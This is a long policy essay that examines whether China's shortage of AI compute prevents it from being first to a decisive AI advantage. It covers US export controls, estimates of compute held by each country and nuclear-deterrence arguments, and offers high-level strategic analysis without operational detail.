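# Whether China's shortage of AI compute rules it out as first to decisive AI

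## The argument that a compute shortage rules China out

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in building AI. Developers in both countries need very large numbers of specialised chips. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which chips Chinese firms may buy and which chipmaking machines they may import. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

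Some people conclude from this shortage that China cannot be the first to build decisive AI, roughly, AI that would let its holder dominate every other state. Others expect the shortage to slow China down without deciding who builds it first, and a few deny that China is short of anything that matters.

### Compute, and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and making or using one is mostly arithmetic on those numbers. In training, the developer feeds data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times on chips working in parallel. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Training takes a large amount of compute up front, while inference takes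 some every time anyone uses the model.

A country with few chips can train fewer or smaller models and run fewer copies of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of an AI that breaks into computers, which is much more dangerous in a million copies than in a thousand. Developers also use compute to run experiments, which is largely how they find better training methods.

More compute has produced better models because developers can use it to train larger models on more data, and performance improves fairly regularly with both. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Developers have responded by using more and more compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the average growth in compute for a frontier training run (one that produces a model among the most capable of its time) at a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.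 At that rate, a developer that started level with the frontier and added no chips for two years would have about an eighteenth of the compute a frontier run required.

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the rated speed of the H100 chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) collects figures that put Nvidia's later B200 at about 2.3 H100e and the Ascend 910C, a leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei, at about three-quarters of one. The world's total AI compute passed 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

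The H100e is a convenient unit, but it counts only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Its biggest omission is memory. AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor, and the processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the same rated speed for Nvidia's H100 and H200, so each counts as one H100e, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data over 40 percent faster. The unit also omits the links between chips, although a large training run spends much of its time passing results from chip to chip. It omits software too. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested Huawei's Ascend 910C, it got about 60 percent of an H100's performance, while the rated speeds suggested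 76 percent. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips, because arithmetic speed alone was a poor guide.

A total in H100e therefore tends to overstate the capacity of a country that relies on Huawei's chips. A national total can also overstate capacity because chips help a training run only if one developer can use them together. Blablová and Rahman found China's domestic chips scattered among dozens of firms.

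### The controls, 2022 to early 2026

Before 2022, the US government mostly targeted individual companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign firms. Exporters need a licence to sell listed goods to these firms. In 2020 the administration extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US technology. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes what followed.

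In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls that covered Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

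In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by limiting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with fewer processing cores but plenty of fast memory, and optimised it for inference and for moving data quickly. By McGuire's comparison, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so an H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100e. That figure doesn't capture the H20's advantages in memory and data speed.

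In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, restricted more chipmaking tools, and added 140 firms to the Entity List. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop Chinese firms from getting US chips through third countries.

The second Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Its policy on chips for the Chinese market changed repeatedly. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion write-down. By August it had approved H20 sales on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds, and Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's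 *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gave the official reason that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". From January 2026, licence officers judged each application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. The government collected its share, now 25 percent, as an import tariff when the chips entered the United States for a compulsory security test. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) considered the legality of this arrangement open to doubt. In November 2026 the bureau tightened controls again with a rule on compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

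So the size of China's shortage depends partly on US export policy, which Washington keeps changing. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The think tank IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the US advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* adds that chip sales get most of the attention while the controls on chipmaking tools hardly change, although Chinese factories need foreign tools to make even their present small output.

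### Four premises

The argument that the shortage rules China out has four premises:

1. Decisive AI needs compute near the frontier. No developer will reach it with a small fraction of what the leaders use.
2. China will lack that compute for as long as it matters.
3. Efficiency, copying and evasion cannot make up the difference. Cleverer methods, imitation of US models, and smuggled or rented chips all help, but not enough.
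4. Whoever gets there first keeps the advantage.

The last of these is necessary even though the other three already imply that China arrives late. If the leader's advantage fades once a rival catches up, then the leader's AI was not decisive, and China could still be first to decisive AI.

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, made the fullest public case for compute in its essay *2028* (May 2026). The essay ranks compute above talent, data and algorithms, arguing that "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", and credits compute with most of the historical gains in capability. On efficiency, it argues that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but do not replace it. If both sides know a method that halves the compute needed for some result, the side with ten times the chips keeps its tenfold advantage. That side can also run more experiments,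 so it should find more such methods. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research.

McGuire, writing against the H200 decision, similarly argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving advanced chips as the only American advantage. Anthropic has a commercial as well as a political stake in tighter controls, because they would hurt the Chinese developers it competes with. Those developers sell cheaper models, and Anthropic accuses them of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of US models for training.

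The best-known opponent of this argument is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. In an April 2026 interview with Patel, Huang said that China already had all the compute it needed to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had just proved unusually good at finding security flaws. He said Chinese firms could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because they have abundant energy to run them. He also said that most progress in AI had come from algorithms, where China's many researchers are its great strength.

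Huang had a clear commercial interest. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent since President Biden took office. By spring 2026, Huang put it at zero (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that he resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

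Huang and Patel spend much of the interview disagreeing about how much compute matters, and they do not quite resolve it. Huang says that a given capability needs a certain amount of compute and that China has passed that threshold. Patel replies that there is no threshold, that every extra chip helps, and that the side with more chips will reach each new capability sooner. Both could be right. If Huang is right about the threshold, China can build what US labs have already built, but this does not show that it could have built it first. Huang himself said that the United States has a hundred times the compute of anywhere else and ought to stay ahead. Still, his point weakens the claim that a compute shortage rules China out, because if China has enough chips to reach a capability at all, who reaches it first also depends on researchers, methods and luck.

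Chinese developers are less optimistic than Huang about their position. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. According to Anthropic, the Chinese claims that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media. Developers who want more chips have an incentive to complain of a shortage, but DeepSeek's complaint is consistent with the chip figures.

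Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raised a different objection two weeks later in his reply to Anthropic, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He disputes Anthropic's timeline, not its chip numbers. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks that a military could field a new capability within weeks. In his book on earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding found that they took decades to spread through economies, and in his research on electricity he found the same for armed forces. He adds that people have been predicting such AI is two years away since at least 2017.

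If Ding is right, two premises of the argument are weaker. "For as long as it matters" would mean a decade or more, long enough for China to build a chip industry, and an early lead in models would give little power until institutions had learned to use them. Export controls may even speed up the growth of that industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how they have galvanised Chinese governments and firms. But Ding has a scholarly stake in slow diffusion, and his cases are technologies that could not help to improve themselves. He concedes that AI might differ, but offers as a counter-example an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it. That experiment is weak evidence for a delay of decades.

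### Behind, or ruled out

China is behind if it reaches a given level of capability later than the United States does, which one can check by comparing models and dates. The stronger claim, that China is ruled out, means that it has no plausible way to reach decisive AI first. A large chip deficit and a lag of some months are compatible with both claims, so it is easy to mistake evidence that China is behind for evidence that it is ruled out.

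Analysts who know the compute figures mostly claim that the shortage will hinder China, not that it rules China out. Blablová and Rahman expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, but in the same passage they wrote that this would make training frontier models much more costly for its developers, not prevent it. McGuire calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia, but that claim concerns the two companies' chip output, not whether China could be first to decisive AI.

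Anthropic is more cautious than its tone suggests. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States and its allies close the loopholes. In its other scenario for 2028, where they do not, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and it allows in its summary that China might take the lead. It also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good, which comes close to denying that whoever is first keeps the advantage. It says Chinese models were only "several months" behind in 2026, despite the chip deficit, because of smuggling, rented chips and copying. On that account, the third premise was not true in 2026 and would become true only if US policy succeeded.

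The stronger conclusion requires all four premises, and any of them could be false. Decisive AI might come from a new method that runs on modest hardware. The United States might sell China the chips, or China might learn to make them before the contest is decided. Copying and evasion might keep the gap so small that one good idea closes it. Or the United States might get there first but lose its lead before it can do anything lasting with it. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent.

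Even if a premise of this argument is false, China could still be well behind, with a real chance of being first to decisive AI but a smaller one than the favourite's.

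## What would make an AI lead decisive

Whether China could be first to decisive AI depends partly on how large a lead counts as decisive. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same definition.

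Whether an AI lead is decisive depends on what its holder could do, regardless of what it wants to do, and on the rivals it faces at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. Russia, for example, could destroy most American cities but is nowhere near dominating the United States.

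Later writers disagree about how much harm a state can suffer and still have a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the state get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They argue that it must therefore reduce the expected harm from retaliation below whatever level it finds unacceptable, and they think it "not at all clear" that any state could. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, requires only that the state have a negligible chance of failing, however much harm it suffers, so a state could hold a decisive advantage and still expect to lose a city or two. He reserves "overwhelming" for an advantage that the state can also use with almost no harm to itself. Patell and Guest's definition is more useful here, because a government too afraid of retaliation to act does not dominate anyone.

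People often say "decisive" when they mean something much weaker. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from arriving early, and it may be small. A military edge helps to win wars, but it may not move a nuclear-armed opponent. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed such cases in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The US economy is about 15 times Russia's and US conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington has limited leverage on anything Moscow cares about enough. The same goes for economic leadership: the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it do much. (A country might in principle outgrow all the others combined, which would be a different matter.)

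Regional dominance is the lesser advantage most easily mistaken for a decisive lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine that the United States loses the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The United States probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. That would be a huge loss of American power, but China would not dominate the United States.

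### First to do what?

"First" could mean that a state is the first to train a model of a given ability, to automate AI research, or to turn AI into power it can use. Training the model requires one developer to have both the compute and the expertise. Automating research also requires enough compute to run many copies of the model and their experiments, and a developer willing to let the copies work autonomously. Turning AI into usable power requires factories, armed forces and officials who trust the results.

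Different states could come first in each. Suppose a US developer trains the first model that can do an AI researcher's job, then holds it back for six months because it fails safety tests. A Chinese developer reaches the same level three months later and immediately sets every copy it can run to work on the next model, so China automates AI research first. Meanwhile South Korea, which already plans to hit North Korean missiles with conventional weapons, buys an older American model and becomes the first to use AI to track mobile launchers in the field. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, sees a real possibility that such tracking systems could spread to South Korea.

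None of these three states dominates the world. Of the three firsts, only usable power could directly satisfy Bostrom's definition. Automating research matters mainly because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Training the best model matters least by itself. Delaney points out that there is no threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the gap in capabilities. The Modern War Institute's essay, drawing on Ding's work on slow diffusion, adds that absorbing a technology at scale has often mattered more than inventing it.

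States may not know who is first. In 1949 aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test, and some senior US officials still refused to believe it had happened. States are unlikely to have a comparable way to detect superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field).

### What the military and cyber routes would have to achieve

People who expect AI to be decisive are usually thinking of weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that advanced AI will design new weapons of mass destruction, or cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one of the more specific versions. In Goldstein and Salib's summary, superintelligent AI would use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable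 them.

To have a decisive lead over a nuclear power, the leader has to remove that power's second strike, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back devastatingly. Much less might be enough against a state without nuclear weapons. Lalwani lists three ways to remove a second strike.

The leader could destroy its rival's whole nuclear arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike. It would have to hit every missile silo, bomber, submarine at sea and truck-mounted launcher at nearly the same moment.

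An attacker could instead stop the order to retaliate from getting through, probably by cyberattack. The US command network alone has more than 150 separate systems, and even disabling them all might not be enough. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to fire if they judge that the country has been destroyed. In the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership had been wiped out.

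The country with the AI lead could also shoot down its rival's nuclear missiles after launch. This would be difficult because missiles between the United States and Russia or China arrive in less than 30 minutes, travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and can release cheap decoys along with their warheads. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

An attacker would probably combine all three. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, 30 would survive, and if missile defences then stopped 90 percent of those, three would get through. Current defences are far from able to stop 90 percent. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts 44 US interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

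*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also describes a slower method, which it calls escalation management. The leader makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and uses deniable attacks and AI-written propaganda to wear the rival down. But nobody can predict which demand will finally provoke a nuclear war.

### The deterrence objection

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that as long as nuclear powers can retaliate after a first strike, even a very large AI lead will not let one dominate another. When both sides can devastate each other, they say, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more and will run more risk, and a state fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

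Some analysts doubt that AI will remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, because the attacker would have to stop all of that country's nuclear weapons at once. Submarines are the biggest obstacle. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, but defenders can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines into the water. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could make the attack fail.

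AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers, since the United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can go through. But the defences are cheap. A country can string netting over its roads, build dummy trucks or drive its launchers faster, all without frontier AI. Better tracking doesn't help against some command posts, because they are in bunkers 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

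Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way to compromise a state's nuclear networks, and the hardest to assess. He sees three obstacles. These networks are among the best defended that any state has. An attacker would need to stay inside them for a long time, and if the defender noticed, it might conclude that a first strike had begun. Testing malware on the real network would carry the same risk, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from what it knew of a closely guarded system.

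The lack of rehearsal affects the whole operation and may be the strongest part of the objection. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because one undetected decoy method could defeat the whole search. AI might estimate the odds better than any human planner, but a president would still have to risk the country on an estimate that nobody had tested in practice.

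*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a simple formula for how sure a leader in a nuclear standoff would need to be that a first strike would disarm the enemy. Let π be the chance that it does, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the loss from striking whatever the outcome. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. Ignoring I, the leader needs π to be at least D/(V + D). That is about 99 percent if retaliation would be a hundred times as bad as victory would be good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large.

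The same work then treats the AI race as a different game, in which the first state to reach AGI dominates the other in every domain and faces no credible second strike. Because it assumes what Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute, its conclusion that deterrence fails is not evidence against their view.

The formula does reveal a weakness in their case, which they acknowledge. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is nearly useless, because the remaining 10 percent would still be catastrophic. US policy has long taken the "damage limitation" view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that took this view far enough would not need to be nearly certain of destroying the whole arsenal before it attacked. But the United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world for several years and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

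### The reply: the obstacles are expensive, not impossible

The most detailed reply is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, by Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He agrees that a disarming strike has been out of reach since the late 1950s, and he thinks the reason is cost, since the technology is roughly known but nobody can afford it at the necessary scale. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, laser satellites can detect one down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. A state could also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

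AI could make missile defence affordable by doing the engineering. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that research and administration, mostly desk work, make up about half to two-thirds of their spending. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He measures success by the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. A defender who uses a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile spends ten times as much as the attacker, but one with a $100,000 interceptor spends only a tenth as much.

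The direction of this argument is convincing, but the numbers fall short. Removing all the research and administration from those companies' costs would make their products two to three times cheaper, not ten. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence for savings there, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But even a tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the missile's price, and his example needs a hundredfold cut. He also accepts that physical experiments would limit how far AI could speed up development.

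Pimpale's better point is that Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly describe a rival that is hiding its weapons, but in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, whose locations are known. An attacker striking without warning would have to find only the few submarines on patrol. Missiles fired from submarines near the target's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

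This plan depends on surprise, but the missile shield that makes it tolerable is hard to hide. Pimpale's long version calls for around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival that saw them going up would disperse its launchers, send out more submarines and build more warheads. He suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something else, such as data centres in space, but one spy could ruin the scheme by revealing it.

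Others expect AI to improve so fast that defenders have no time to adapt. Winter-Levy grants that the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can respond, and Lalwani says a sudden leap could change the calculation. The most worrying case is an advance a rival cannot see, such as software that finds launchers in images the leader already has. Winter-Levy answers that armies and governments would still be slow to trust and use what the AI gave them.

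Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far intelligence can overcome physical limits. Goldstein and Salib warn against both underrating AI and assuming godlike systems that can do anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. Nobody can rule out an invention that makes submarines easy to detect throughout the oceans. But the same kind of AI could invent better decoys, so a lead helps most against a rival with little AI of its own.

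### Years ahead, against a secure arsenal

If the United States were three years ahead of China in AI but China's nuclear forces could still retaliate, the United States might win almost any conventional war, break into most civilian networks and grow its economy much faster. It could probably get its way in many disputes that China would not risk nuclear war over. But it could not safely order the Chinese government to disband, so even this enormous lead would not be decisive by Bostrom's definition.

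A US lead in AI would become decisive if the United States used those years to neutralise China's nuclear arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that it "probably" could not, because China could use its own AI to design countermeasures, and each improvement would give it time to develop the next. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry, so it looks more vulnerable in the long run, and smaller nuclear powers look more vulnerable still. An arsenal that is secure today will therefore protect China only if China keeps adapting it, which requires staying within some distance of the AI frontier.

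If China were three years ahead instead, its task would be at least as hard as America's. American submarines sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific, and with only about 600 warheads, China could not spare enough to blanket large areas of ocean.

A high bar for decisive AI therefore makes it less likely that either country will ever reach it. Training the best model first, or even automating research first, would not be enough for the United States, because China could lose both races and still keep its independence. Matching or briefly passing the best American model would not be enough for China, because it would also have to overcome the US deterrent.

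The high bar for a decisive lead also makes factories matter more. Making satellites, drones and interceptors takes an industrial base, which is why Pimpale thinks a longer contest favours China. Compute would still matter, since AI has to design the weapons before anyone can build them. Delaney notes that China's compute shortage could hold it back even if it had the same models as the United States.

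A lower standard for what counts as decisive has to apply to both countries. If control of the western Pacific is enough, the United States could win without disarming China, but China might also win with a smaller AI lead, or none, because it would be fighting close to home.

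## How large the compute deficit is

By most estimates, the United States has seven to fourteen times as much compute as China. The ratio depends on whether one compares the chips each country has accumulated, the chips it adds each year, its largest data centre, or its spending.

### Shares of the world's stock

Epoch AI used customs records, and added the chips China makes itself, to estimate that the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which makes them easier to trace. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same study that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China therefore has little more than half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

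Another estimate of China's compute is half as large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The two figures differ mainly because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. That count gives China 5 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about one million. Epoch AI estimates smuggled compute at about 660,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes roughly another 200,000 to Alibaba, Cambricon and other smaller Chinese makers. Adding both brings China to nearly 1.9 million, or a little over 9 percent, which is close to the import figure.

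The import count also runs into 2026, and it assigns each chip to the country where it ends up. A Chinese-owned server in Malaysia is therefore Chinese in the ownership count but Malaysian in the import count. In both counts, China's total excludes the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Yearly additions and spending

The American share is growing. In the first half of 2026 the United States took 78 percent of the world's new AI compute, according to 何. New purchases matter a great deal because the compute that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. In the third quarter of 2026 the US firm Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's own AI chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. That is about as much as China had accumulated by the end of 2025. Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total, according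 to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

Chinese companies have also greatly increased their spending. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. This excludes ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, which the analysis calls the largest spender. If ByteDance spent more than the average of the other three, the four together spent at least $26 billion that quarter, a rate of over $100 billion a year.

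Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The four companies' share would be about a tenth of that, or less if they spent some of their money on things other than AI. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports.

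China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count data centres of every kind and find over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States. They also report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year. This suggests that chips are the main bottleneck. However, they note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so their figures also need some caution.

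### The largest sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye worked this out largely from satellite images. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a building can run only as many chips as its equipment can cool. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on and around each building and used the units' type, size and number to estimate how much heat they could remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the formulas for these estimates come from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

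Cottier and Bye left the northern part of the campus out of their estimate because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Four other buildings could support up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them appeared to be running by August 2026, based partly on coloured traces that moving fans had left in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for those three, assuming that about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment, the reported rate for the area.

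To estimate the number of chips from power, the analysts looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, which they converted to H100e using the chips' rated speeds.

Each step in the estimate adds error. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. The 90 percent range for Horinger's compute is wider, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave for the American site in August.

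By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to almost 1.5 million H100e, which lowers Horinger to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's compute. But Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e, or about 8 percent of Colossus 2's compute. It projects 388,000 there by late 2027, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 should have by early that year. There may also be larger Chinese sites that nobody outside China has found. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little information is public.

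Electricity is a poor guide to a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data centre with almost the same power as Horinger but only 32,000 H100e, because it uses Nvidia's H20 chips. A megawatt supports about 190 H100e at Zhangbei, 480 at Horinger and nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Huang argues that China can use its abundant energy to make up for weaker chips, but this would take about two and a half times the electricity for the same compute, and it would work only if Huawei can make enough chips.

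### Counting everything China can use

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried to include rented compute as well, and estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 came from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling, 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million from rented machines abroad. The total is about 9 percent of the world's compute without the rented machines and 14 percent with them. The lower figure agrees well with Epoch AI's import count, but Zakaria took many of the inputs from Epoch AI, so this isn't independent confirmation.

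The rented compute is the least certain part. Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use it for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the foreign sites. A reader commented under the article that this delay hardly matters, which seems right because the chips that need to exchange data quickly are all in the foreign data centre. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are a likelier obstacle.

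Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, started instead from what China uses its compute for:

- He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar services keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If chips that serve users are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
- For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added half again because he suspected underreporting. Scaling this up to the other Chinese developers gave another 128,000 H100e.
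- He assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment. Dividing the sum, about 558,000, by 0.2 gave 2.8 million.

Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after they had finished, but the match is still weak evidence. Corvino's result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which he based on conversations and other people's guesses. With 10 percent he would have got 5.6 million, and with 30 percent 1.9 million.

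He also seems to count idle time twice. His 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for a request or the next training run. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, he should have divided only the working chips, about 270,000 on average, by 20 percent, which gives about 1.4 million.

An official Chinese figure is lower still. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 billion billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so this could be consistent with China having a million H100e or more by the end of the year.

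These counts leave room for anything from about one to five million H100e at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about five million.

### From a ratio to years

The compute gap can be measured in years, by how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now. If US compute grows by a factor of *g* every year and is now *R* times China's, it equaled China's present total *t* years ago, where *g*^*t* = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*. With a tenfold gap and US compute growing 2.5-fold a year, *t* is 2.30 / 0.92, or about 2.5 years.

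How many years a compute gap represents depends on how fast compute grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold gap equals only 1.9 years of growth.

| Comparison | Ratio | Years at 2.5× growth | Years at 3.3× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese shares of compute since 2022 | 7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
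| Colossus 2 and Bayin Ulanqab | 12 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
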